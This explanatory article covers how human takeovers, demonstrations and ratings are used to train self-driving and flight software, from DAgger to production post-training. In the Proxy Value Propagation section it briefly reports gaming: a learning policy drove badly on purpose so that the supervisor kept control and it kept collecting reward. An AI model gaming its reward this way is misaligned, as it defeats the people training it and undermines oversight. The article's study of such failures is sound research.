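# Human feedback in autonomous driving and flight: how it is used to improve safety and where it fails

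## What counts as human feedback to a self-driving car or an aircraft?

In automated driving and flight, human feedback is information from people that developers use to train or adjust the software controlling a vehicle. Some of it is deliberate, as when a test driver shows the software how to merge or an office worker marks the cyclists in a photograph. Much of it comes from people who are doing something else, such as a driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a kerb. Researchers have also tried using involuntary signals such as heart rate.

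The most familiar case is the takeover, when a person takes control from the automation. In August 2026 the motoring journalist Lei Xing was driving a Tesla with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software on when it approached a railway crossing. Xing said he braked because the car kept going while the warning lights were flashing. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) counted this as at least the third such incident the outlet had documented that year. In a letter urging the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate, Senator Markey's office cited an NBC News finding that at least six Tesla owners had had crashes or near-collisions at or near railway tracks.

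Carmakers differ in how much their cars record when a person takes over. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of production cars that drive through Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai while a driver or safety tester supervises. At each takeover, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including the sensor readings, the path the software had planned and what the person did instead. In one example, a sanitation worker enters the car's path and the software leaves too little room. Other cars save much less. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that many driver-assistance systems have limited means of recording what happened, and that a manufacturer may not know of a crash until the owner gets in touch.

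A vehicle's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. In the cars that Ren and colleagues studied, the policy is a neural network with about 140 million adjustable numbers. It takes in seven camera views and laser scans, produces 32 candidate paths for the next six seconds, scores them, and sends the best-scoring one to the controls. It repeats this process ten times a second. At a crossing like Xing's, a better policy would score a path that ends before the rails highest.

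Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the actions people took in the same situations. For example, developers record people stopping at flashing lights and adjust the network until its planned paths are close to theirs. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error, often in a simulator, to increase a numerical reward. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …, where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Someone has to specify r, and it is harder to choose the right penalty for squeezing past a cyclist than to assign a large one for hitting a train. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, in which developers estimate the reward from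 people's feedback and then train the policy using that estimate.

### The kinds of feedback

| Kind | Who gives it | When | What the system can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A driver or pilot doing the task by hand | Mostly before release, on the road or in a simulator | What a competent person does in a given situation |
| Takeover | A supervisor: driver, safety driver, pilot or operator | During operation, at a moment the supervisor picks | That someone wanted a different course, and which course they took |
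| Preference rating | A passenger, a pedestrian or a study participant | After watching one or more behaviours | Which behaviour people think better, and so an estimate of the reward |
| Label on sensor data | An annotator at a screen | After the drive | What an object is and where it is, but not how to drive around it |
| Answer from a remote worker | A person in a remote-assistance centre | During a driverless trip, after the vehicle sends a request | How to read one unusual scene; a stored answer can also become a training example |
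| Implicit feedback | A driver, passenger or pilot, without meaning to | Throughout the trip | An estimate of the person's stress, comfort or attention |

Demonstrations and takeovers can look alike in a log, since both show a person driving. The definitions in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguish them. In a demonstration, the person offers a path ξ as a good example, regardless of what the software would have done. In a correction, the person changes a path ξ that the software produced, so that ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ, where Δξ is the change and ≻ means "is better than". Only a correction therefore includes a comparison. On a real road, that comparison is less certain than the formula suggests, because the car never finishes its planned path and nobody finds out whether that path would have hit anything.

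A takeover doesn't always mean that the software got something wrong. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,659 short recordings of driver assistance switching off, from 327 drivers and 22 makes of vehicle. The driver braked first in 39.6% of them, steered first in 25.3% and pressed the accelerator first in 13.5%. Another 13.7% showed no driver input at the moment of the switch, and the researchers attributed these to the system. Many of the drivers were making a turn, entering a roundabout or stopping where they wanted to. Only 285 recordings, under 2%, met the researchers' test for critical danger: less than three seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead at current speeds, or less than 0.8 seconds behind it. That test ignores danger from the side, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, a developer who treats every takeover as an error report will train the policy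 to avoid a good deal of sound driving.

Preference ratings can come from people outside the car. To learn what pedestrians find suitable, Fox and Ludvig (2024), in *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models*, had 124 people judge how a simulated car behaved at a crossing, and used the judgements to adjust the car's reward over repeated rounds. Labels come from annotators, who are even further removed from the car. They could in principle mark every frame, but that is expensive. *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* (Emami, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper method called active learning, in which the software selects the cases where its confidence is low and people label only those.

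All of these require something of the person. Bacciu, Akarmazyan and colleagues (2021), in *TEACHING*, argue that users who are repeatedly asked for feedback tend to stop interacting with the system. Their EU-funded project, whose main uses included cars and avionics, proposed to read people's physical, emotional and mental state from wearable and cabin sensors and adapt the automation to it. Such readings are harder to interpret than a button press because, as Metz and colleagues point out, implicit feedback needs a statistical model to turn the measurement into a judgement. A racing pulse may mean that the car took the bend too fast, or that the passenger is running late.

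Silence is also hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues note that when people are free to object and don't, a developer can take that as agreement. A supervisor who lets the car carry on may well approve of its driving, but may also be looking at a phone instead of the road.

### Teaching and guarding

Engineers use "human in the loop" for both the annotator in an office and the driver with a foot over the brake. *Human In The Loop*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, applies the term to people who help train or evaluate a model and to people who catch its errors while it operates. It uses a separate term, "human on the loop", for someone who monitors the system and steps in only in exceptional cases, a definition that fits Xing.

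A more useful distinction here is when the feedback takes effect. A person can teach the system, which changes later versions of the software, or guard it by changing what the vehicle does now. An annotator only teaches. A remote worker who tells a stuck taxi which lane is open helps immediately, but teaches the system only if the company stores the answer and trains on it.

One takeover can both control the car in the moment and teach it for later. Xing braked and kept the car away from the train, which took only seconds. For the system to learn from that braking, the car has to save the event and send it to the developer, who has to select it, train on it and release the result. Any of these steps can fail without the driver knowing. In an example from Emami and colleagues, an operator deliberately does both. A car struggles on a street where pedestrians cross wherever they like, and the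 operator, who knows the area, overrides its action and also adds to its reward so that it gives pedestrians priority in future.

A takeover can also provide useful feedback without preventing harm. In April 2026, Electrek (2026) reported the account of a Tesla owner named Brown, whose car drove across a railway line as a train approached. Brown braked only on the far side, and the touchscreen then displayed the question "Autopilot disengaged, what happened?" The danger had passed, but an answer could still have taught the developer something. In *DTCCL* (2025), a more automated method for driverless buses, the person's only contribution is to intervene. The disengagement (the official word for a takeover) triggers an update that runs without human supervision.

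### Drivers, passengers and pilots

Whether anyone is there to guard depends on the kind of automation. The engineering society SAE International and the standards body ISO share a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, and iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* reproduces much of its text. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the automation steers, controls speed or does both, while a person does the rest of the driving and watches the automation. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", as Xing was using it, counts as driver assistance despite its name.

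Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task, usually only within stated conditions such as one city district or slow motorway traffic. At Level 3, someone in the vehicle must be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself.

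The levels describe the role a designer expects a person to play, which may differ from what the person does. Under the standard, someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a negligent one. NHTSA applies a similarly strict rule to crash reports, counting automation as in use if it was on at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, even if the driver took over at the last moment.

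Who can give feedback depends on whether the car assists a driver or drives itself. With driver assistance, every owner supervises the car, so the developer gets many takeovers from people whose skill and attention vary widely. A driverless taxi has nobody inside to take over, but its developer gets takeovers from safety drivers during testing. Waymo (2017), writing about the reports that California publishes, called them "a natural part of the testing process". Once the safety driver leaves, the developer has to rely more on labels, ratings and answers from remote workers. The trade magazine Assembly reported that the 2021 edition of the SAE standard added separate terms for remote assistance and remote driving. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice but does not steer it.

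SAE's scale covers only road vehicles, so aircraft have no SAE level. An airline pilot's role is most like that of a driver using driver assistance. The autopilot holds the altitude, heading or route the crew selects, the crew monitors it, and the captain remains responsible for the flight. Normally, one pilot flies, by hand or through the autopilot, while another monitors. Disconnecting the autopilot corresponds to a driver's takeover.

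Pilots and drivers play similar roles in guarding against automation errors, and IEEE lists aviation among the fields that have long required a person at specific points of control. They differ in how their corrections help improve the system. A conventional autopilot follows control rules that engineers wrote and regulators approved, and it does not retrain itself on the crew's corrections. Pilots' actions influence later designs through flight recordings, simulator trials and incident reports. Learned policies are more common in drone research, where the supervisor may be on the ground with a handheld controller. Emami and colleagues review many of these policies.

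### What "dependable" means

Supporters of human feedback say it makes self-driving cars and aircraft more dependable, a word that engineers define fairly exactly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the original definition of dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" matters because people can trust a car without good reason. The paper's alternative definition, which works better as a test, is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

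Dependability in this sense has five parts: availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. An available system works when someone needs it, and a reliable one keeps working properly over time. A safe system doesn't cause disasters for the people using it or for anything around it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system improperly, and maintainability means that engineers can repair and modify it. Improving one can worsen another. A robotaxi that halts whenever its software has low confidence may hit fewer things but will strand its passengers. A car that accepts new software every few weeks is very maintainable, but each release is another chance for an improper alteration.

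Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a driving policy that never learned what flashing lights at a railway crossing mean. An error is a wrong state inside the system, such as a planned path across the rails. A failure happens when the error affects the car's behavior and it drives on. A supervisor who brakes provides fault tolerance, because the fault is still in the software but the person stops it from causing a collision. Training on the record afterwards is an attempt at fault removal. If the training does not work, other drivers will face the same fault at later crossings.

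In the event at Xing's crossing, the system worked if it includes the driver, since the car did not collide with the train, but failed if it is the software alone. Driver assistance is designed on the assumption that a driver is watching, so the driver counts as part of the system. A Level 4 automated driving system has to be dependable without the driver.

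## How does a driving model learn while a person supervises it?

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy only on recordings of people driving. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. When the policy makes a small steering error, the car ends up in a position the recordings barely cover, and the policy then makes a bigger error.

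*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy trained only to copy an expert can fail to learn how to recover from mistakes. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart round a track floating in space, and a simple policy learned to copy the steering from the game's images. The kart kept falling off the track. Training on more of the person's laps didn't help, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries to copy. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because it had never learned how to get away from them.

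### How the errors add up

Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, Ross and colleagues give this bound for plain copying:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The square comes from multiplying the chance of an error by the number of steps it can affect. The chance of making at least one error in T decisions is at most Tε. After an error, the policy may be in situations that no recording covers, so the bound applies the maximum penalty to every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

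Suppose a policy has an error rate of 0.0001 on a drive of 1,000 steps, which lasts 100 seconds at ten decisions a second, the rate in the production cars described earlier. The chance of an error is at most 10%, and an error can add at most 1,000 steps off the road. On average, the policy could therefore spend up to 100 more steps, or ten seconds, off the road than the expert. On a drive twice as long, that limit is four times as high. Many policies will do better, but Ross and colleagues point to problems where the extra harm does grow with the square of T.

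A second bound applies when ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. It needs one more quantity, u, which is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

With the same numbers, the bound is now 0.1u. If a good driver needs two seconds, or 20 steps, to correct a steering error, then u is at most 20 and the extra cost is at most 2. But some errors can't be corrected. After a collision, every remaining step may be lost, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to 100. Learning to recover therefore helps much more with drifting out of lane than with pulling out in front of a lorry.

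Comparing 100 with 0.1u also makes the second method look a little better than it is, because the two error rates refer to different situations. A policy that errs once in 10,000 decisions on recorded driving may err far more often in the situations its own mistakes lead to. To get the better bound, a developer has to lower the error rate in those situations too, which requires someone to demonstrate what to do in them.

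### DAgger and HG-DAgger

The method that Ross and colleagues proposed for this is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the computer records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
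5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also control the vehicle at some randomly chosen steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations that a better policy would never get into.

Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies stays within the second bound plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. In the example above, that constant could easily be larger than 0.1u. The guarantee is weak if the chosen type of policy can't represent good driving, because ε is the error of the best single policy of that type across all the situations collected. The proof also assumes unlimited driving in each round, an expert who can label every situation, and a convex training loss, which modern neural networks generally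 don't have. If the number of drives per round is limited, the number of rounds needed in the basic proof grows with the square of uT.

In the kart game, DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. With an earlier method that mixed old and new policies at random, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. These results come from a single track in a game, with the kart moving at a fixed speed.

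Real drivers find step 3 awkward because they steer partly by feeling how the car responds, and in DAgger the car may be responding to the policy instead. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argued that when control switches randomly between person and policy, the steering seems to lag and people change how they drive. The paper compared this to the oscillations a pilot can cause by overcorrecting an aircraft. The recorded answers then become worse examples of good driving.

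In the "human-gated" version, the policy drives until the supervisor judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The supervisor then takes full control, drives back to safety, and returns control to the policy. Only the supervisor's actions during these recoveries go into the training set.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars about every 30 metres, which the policy had to weave between. They started every policy from 10,000 recorded human actions, then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, on eight obstacle layouts, the human-gated policy learned faster than plain copying or DAgger, as measured by collisions and road departures per metre. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time, and the researchers suspected that the apparent lag in the steering was the cause.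 They also trained and tested policies on a real MG car, with obstacles that existed only in software. A driver who could see the obstacles used a second steering wheel, and a safety driver watched throughout.

Kelly and colleagues warned that the method doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger. The method also wastes information, because it keeps the supervisor's actions but discards what the car was about to do.

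### Learning from the action that the person overrode

Reinforcement learning can use both actions. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) introduced HACO, an early driving method of this kind. HACO learns from takeovers and partial demonstrations, with a constraint that keeps the policy from relying too much on the supervisor. In simulated driving, it produced fewer safety violations during training than ordinary reinforcement learning or imitation learning. But it also learned to drive timidly, going slowly and often giving way at junctions, because supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing it down.

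*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that later work has built on. It uses a value function Q(s, a), a network's estimate of how good it is to take action a in situation s. Proxy Value Propagation learns this estimate from takeovers alone, without the engineer-written rewards used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

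While the car drives itself, the computer stores each situation s, the policy's action aₙ and the next situation s′ in a "novice buffer". When the supervisor takes over, the policy goes on proposing actions but only the person's action aₕ reaches the wheels. The computer then stores s, aₙ, aₕ and s′ in a separate "human buffer". For each entry in the human buffer, training reduces

(Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₙ) + 1)²

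which pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. For entries in both buffers, training also reduces

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation. This pulls the value of each action towards slightly less than the value of the best thing the car could do next. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards whichever actions have the highest values.

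Suppose a car trained this way came to Xing's railway crossing. Braking would get a value near +1, and carrying on, the overridden action, would get a value near −1. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, the value of the ordinary driving one second earlier would move towards 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The −1 would not lower the value of approaching the crossing, because the second formula counts only the best action available next, which is braking.

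Giving a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the overridden ones fails, according to Peng and colleagues, because a normal reward update requires the outcome of an action, and the overridden action was never carried out. That leaves only the +1, which the policy collects whenever the person is driving. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful however much help it got, because it could earn the most reward by driving so badly that the supervisor never gave back control.

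The method also treats every step without a takeover as acceptable driving, even if the supervisor wasn't watching.

Peng and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, using a grid puzzle, the driving simulators MetaDrive and CARLA, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V. People trained the policies with a keyboard, gamepad or steering wheel. These policies learned faster and performed better than those trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no human help. In a user study, the method also did better than other ways of learning from people and was easier to work with.

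### Training on a real road

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used the method on the roads of Tianjin University's campus. Their value function estimates a mean and a spread of outcomes for each action, whereas Proxy Value Propagation estimates a single number. When the person takes over, training still moves the estimated value of their action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. The policy also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which encourages it to explore.

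The first comparison of methods used MetaDrive, with 20 road layouts for training and 10 others for testing. People supervised the driving with a steering wheel. The safety cost in the table counts collisions.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total training steps | Safety cost in training | Crashes per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a person (DSAC) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
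| Behavioural cloning | 50,000 | 50,000 | Not applicable | 0.12 | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 50,000 | 56 | 2.1 | 30% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 15,700 | 50,000 | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 14,800 | 50,000 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |

Supervision made the biggest difference during training. Without a supervisor, the car had about twelve times as many collisions per step as with the new method, and needed 20 times as many steps. The new method had about half the crash rate of Proxy Value Propagation. It also completed more drives, but with three runs of each, that difference is small enough to be chance. Behavioural cloning had few crashes because the car didn't get far. The human demonstrator completed 97% of drives, well above the best policy.

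On campus, the car started with an untrained policy and learned while it drove a fixed route among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A driver could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is about 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two. At first the car behaved almost randomly and the driver took over constantly. By 40,000 steps it drove straight but at an unsteady speed. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers made the traffic more complicated, and then fell. By 80,000 steps the car could complete the route alone. It then drove a second route it hadn't trained on, passing a parked vehicle and getting through a busy junction.

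That is good evidence that a car can learn basic driving on a real road in an afternoon without an engineer writing a reward. It is weak evidence about safety, because Li and colleagues ran no other method on the road and didn't report the collision rate there or the number of supervisors. The policy's task was also easier than a production car's, because other software had turned the sensor readings into 240 distances to nearby objects, the car's position in its lane and the next 30 points on its route.

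### How much supervision, and from whom?

Training a car will be expensive if every hour of it needs a skilled driver's full attention. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* with 40 people aged 21 to 34, using a driving simulator with a steering wheel and three screens. The policy controlled only the steering and had to overtake other vehicles without a collision. A participant took control by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and the policy regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

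Unlike Peng's group, Wu and colleagues kept a written reward, with penalties for getting close to the road edge or the vehicle ahead, for jerky steering and for crashing. They also trained the policy on human actions. These get more weight when the value network rates the person's action well above the policy's own, and none when it rates the person's action as worse. The weight also shrinks as training goes on. This should protect the policy from poor human guidance, although the value network is itself still learning.

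Ten licensed drivers trained policies with this method and with two older ways of using human guidance. The new method needed 171 training drives to reach a reward that one of the older methods took all 500 to reach. Wu and colleagues then tested the policies in five traffic scenes not used in training, counting a drive as a success if the car reached the finish without a collision. Their method succeeded every time. DAgger and reinforcement learning without a person both managed 84.6%, behavioural cloning 73.1%, and the two older guided methods 76.9% and 65.3%. These percentages are consistent with 26 test drives per method, in which case 84.6% means four failures. Both older guided methods did worse than reinforcement learning without a person, which the researchers attributed to poor human actions disrupting the training. Human feedback can therefore make a policy worse if the algorithm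 gives it too much weight.

The same ten people also tried a lighter schedule, watching only 30 of every 100 drives. They steered for 14.9% of steps on this schedule, compared with 25.0% under constant supervision, and found it less tiring. The final policies did not differ significantly. Wu and colleagues also found no significant difference between practised and unpractised participants, or between people with and without a driving licence. Ten people are too few to support their conclusion that the method needs no particular expertise. The practised group's average reward was noticeably higher (−0.21 against −0.48), and a larger study might have confirmed the gap.

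In a further test, 15 new participants guided an already trained policy for ten drives, and the policy then drove 20 more alone. With the new method, it kept most of its improvement. With one of the older methods, it lost the improvement, because that method had used the human actions to update its value estimates without also pushing the policy towards them. The result matters to developers who want to correct a car that already drives fairly well, though it comes entirely from the simulator.

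*Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, including Wu, 2026) combines several value networks to rate human actions more reliably. Across three safety-critical driving tasks, the method used its training data 167% more efficiently than standard reinforcement learning and performed 14% better than an earlier human-guided method. The researchers varied the simulated conditions and cleaned up the camera images to make simulation and reality look more alike, then moved the policy to a real vehicle. Li and colleagues trained on real roads, which avoids the gap between simulation and reality but exposes traffic to the mistakes of a model that is still learning.

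### Should the person or the software decide when to intervene?

In HG-DAgger and Proxy Value Propagation, the person has to notice the problem. In other methods, the software requests help when its confidence is low, which saves the supervisor effort. Peng and colleagues object that this is risky for anyone inside the car, because the people aboard don't fully control when they get to drive. The software may also fail to request help when it needs it, because a policy can have high confidence in a wrong action.

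Kelly and colleagues had already tried using human takeovers to identify when a driving model is in danger. They trained several networks side by side and used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. They recorded this uncertainty each time the human took over, then averaged the last quarter of the readings to set a danger threshold. They suggested that a car could later switch to a more cautious controller whenever its uncertainty rose above this threshold.

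In 2026, Wasif, Moore and colleagues, in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), gave the software the first move. Their system, RAIL, computes a risk score from three warning signs: the car isn't following its planned curve, a collision is close, or the laser readings look abnormal. With rᵢ as the strength of each sign from 0 to 1 and wᵢ as its weight, the score is

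1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

The three signs have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the collision sign is at 0.9 and the other two are at 0.1, the score is about 0.40, which is above the threshold of 0.3. The software then blends the policy's action with a safer one, such as braking or limiting speed. A person can still override the result, and training emphasizes takeovers and near misses.

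RAIL hardly changed safety in ordinary simulated driving. Over five runs in MetaDrive, it had 0.75 safety violations per test drive, against 0.78 for HACO and 0.76 for HAIM-DRL, another method that learns from a human supervisor. In CARLA, it completed slightly more drives than either but had slightly more violations (12.38, against 12.14 for HACO and 11.25 for HAIM-DRL). RAIL did clearly better when Wasif and colleagues simulated attacks on the car. With false steering and acceleration commands, a person had to take over in 37% of drives, compared with 90% for HACO and 74% for HAIM-DRL. With a phantom obstacle in the laser readings, a person had to take over in 3% of drives, compared with 24% for HACO and 17% for HAIM-DRL. The three warning signs were chosen to catch the kinds of trouble these attacks produced, so the results are weaker evidence about dangers that nobody anticipated.

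*Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed rule to determine when a person should take over. The rule added up the car's closeness to obstacles, its distance from the planned path and the mismatch between the expected and actual situation, and started a takeover when the total was too high. The person then corrected the car with a keyboard. A network learned from these corrections to predict what a person would do and how likely a takeover was. After training, it used that probability to mix human-like actions into the original policy's driving without needing a person.

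This network was tested only in CARLA, where it was added to three existing driving policies. The strongest was LMDrive, whose driving score on long routes rose from 27.0 to 35.6. That score combines the share of the route completed with a violation score, for which higher is better. On long routes, the cars got further but broke more rules or hit more things. LMDrive's violation score on those routes fell from 0.724 to 0.650, and the other two policies' scores also fell. On shorter routes, the violation score improved. The gain in LMDrive's driving score is also uncertain, because multiplying its average completion by its average violation score gives 34.0 before the network was added and 35.6 after.

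Other results from Shi and colleagues fit the older work better. The model scored 35.6 with corrections from experienced drivers and 34.5 with corrections from inexperienced ones, a small difference like the one Wu's group reported. When the researchers removed the DAgger loop and trained once on a fixed set of recordings, the score fell to 12.7, less than half of what LMDrive scored with no human corrections. The compounding errors that Ross and colleagues described in 2010 were still the largest problem in the design.

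The biggest reduction in human effort comes from outside driving. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. At intervals, an automated helper left the learning policy in control, steered the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or ran a pre-written sequence of movements. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under a method that relied on an operator for corrections. The arm succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, compared with 83.67% under the other method.

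The policy was still receiving some kind of assistance for 56% of the steps, nearly all of it automated. In tests on two of the tasks, success fell to zero without the pre-written movements, so engineers had done much of the teaching in advance by writing them. To stop the policy from depending on this help, Lin and colleagues regularly switched it off for a short period and checked how far the arm got, extending the period when the arm did well. A car could use the same idea, but it would still need someone ready to brake when it tested itself at a junction, because it can't safely fail and try again as a gripper can.

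## How are takeover records and human ratings used to update driving software?

The developer of the production cars that Ren and colleagues studied later retrains the driving policy on thousands of the cars' takeover records. The cars don't learn while they drive. This further training of a model that already works is called post-training.

In the case of the sanitation worker, the supervisor took over and steered left. For that swerve to change how other cars drive, the developer has to check that the recording is usable and work out what the car should have done, and how early. The developer then retrains the policy, tests it and sends it to the fleet.

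### From the road to the training set

In the raw one-minute recordings, 35.8% of takeovers concerned navigation (such as a missed right turn), 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% obstacles. The rest concerned braking, traffic signals and other issues.

Ren and colleagues discarded recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path, which left 11,162 takeovers with about four million usable frames. This filter removes faulty recordings but not needless takeovers, so it would keep a recording of a driver who took over to stop at a shop.

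*DTCCL*, the method for driverless buses, filtered takeovers more strictly. It counted a takeover only if 30 frames of automated driving came immediately before 20 frames of manual driving, which excluded momentary switches. It then replayed every takeover in a simulator with the original policy in control and kept only the cases where the policy consistently failed, which left 756. The replay removes casual takeovers, but it will also remove any real failure that the simulator can't reproduce.

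### Moving the correction earlier

Suppose the policy plans six seconds ahead and the supervisor takes over after four. The simplest training target is the path the car actually took. For the first four seconds of that path, the software drives towards the worker, and for the last two, the supervisor swerves. A policy that copies the whole path learns to make the mistake and then correct it late.

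Ren and colleagues keep the swerve but start it sooner. Let p(s) be the car's recorded position s seconds from now, measured from where it is now. A six-second path has 60 points, one every 0.1 seconds, and point k of the shifted path is

p(0.1k + Δ) − p(Δ)

where Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. The first term takes the position from Δ seconds further into the recording. Subtracting the second term moves the whole path back so that it starts at the car. With Δ at 2, the swerve begins after two seconds instead of four. At 36 km/h, the car would start to move over about 20 metres sooner. The end of the path comes from real positions later in the recording, so nobody has to guess where the car would have gone.

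The shift also causes errors on bends. If the supervisor was following a bend, the shifted path turns before the road does. In two of the researchers' four illustrated cases, a right turn at night and a tightly curved ramp, some shifted paths leave the drivable area. The researchers reject a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s, or its heading by more than 30 degrees, but some bad paths pass both checks.

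They therefore add 32 paths proposed by the deployed policy, plus three copies of each, randomly stretched or squeezed along and across the road. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, that makes 134 candidates for a single moment.

### Choosing a better target

A separate network, the scorer, rates how desirable each candidate is in that scene. It learns by reducing two penalties, or losses.

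The matching loss is low when the scorer gives its highest score to the candidate nearest the car's actual path. That path is a reasonable target when a person is driving, or when the software is driving and nobody objects. The loss counts only a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover, because the path is a poor target then.

The takeover loss applies only in the six seconds before a takeover. It pushes the score of the recorded path below a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. This trains the scorer to treat the recorded path as probably bad, but doesn't indicate which alternative is good. The loss also treats every takeover as justified, so a needless one trains the scorer to give a good path a lower score.

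To reduce that damage, the developer replaces a target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 points higher than the recorded path. With these limits, about 34% of the targets in that period changed. When Ren and colleagues removed both limits, about 78% changed and the policy's success rate in testing fell from 81.4% to 79.4%, which suggests that some of what drivers and software had done before the takeovers was worth keeping.

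The policy then trains on the revised targets. This training changes only the parts of the network that propose and choose paths, not the parts that detect objects and map the road. The scorer isn't installed in the car, so the updated software needs no extra computing power on the road.

### Did the updated policy drive better?

Ren and colleagues tested the policies on takeovers held out of training. They rebuilt each scene with 4D Gaussian splatting, which turns recorded camera and laser data into a moving three-dimensional scene. The simulator can then generate the data the car's sensors would record from a new position, so the test is closed-loop, meaning that a steering error changes what the car encounters next.

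A run succeeded if the policy produced valid paths and the car avoided vehicles, other obstacles and kerbs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for the 587 valid scenes.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Passed before the update | Passed after direct copying | Passed after the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
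| Going round an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic without a protected signal | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Copying the takeovers directly helped overall, so even unedited takeovers contain useful lessons. But it made the policy slightly worse at cut-ins, with a net loss of five scenes in 245, and at going round obstacles, with a net loss of one in 49. These losses could be chance. The policy could also have learned to react late, which would hurt it in cut-ins because they leave little time.

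The length of the shift seemed to matter a great deal. With only the half-second shift available, the policy passed 75.3% of scenes, no better than direct copying. It passed 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.5% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Many supervisors may therefore have acted about two seconds after the car should have changed course. But the jump from 75.9% to 81.5% is surprisingly abrupt, and some of it may be luck, since each setting has only one published result.

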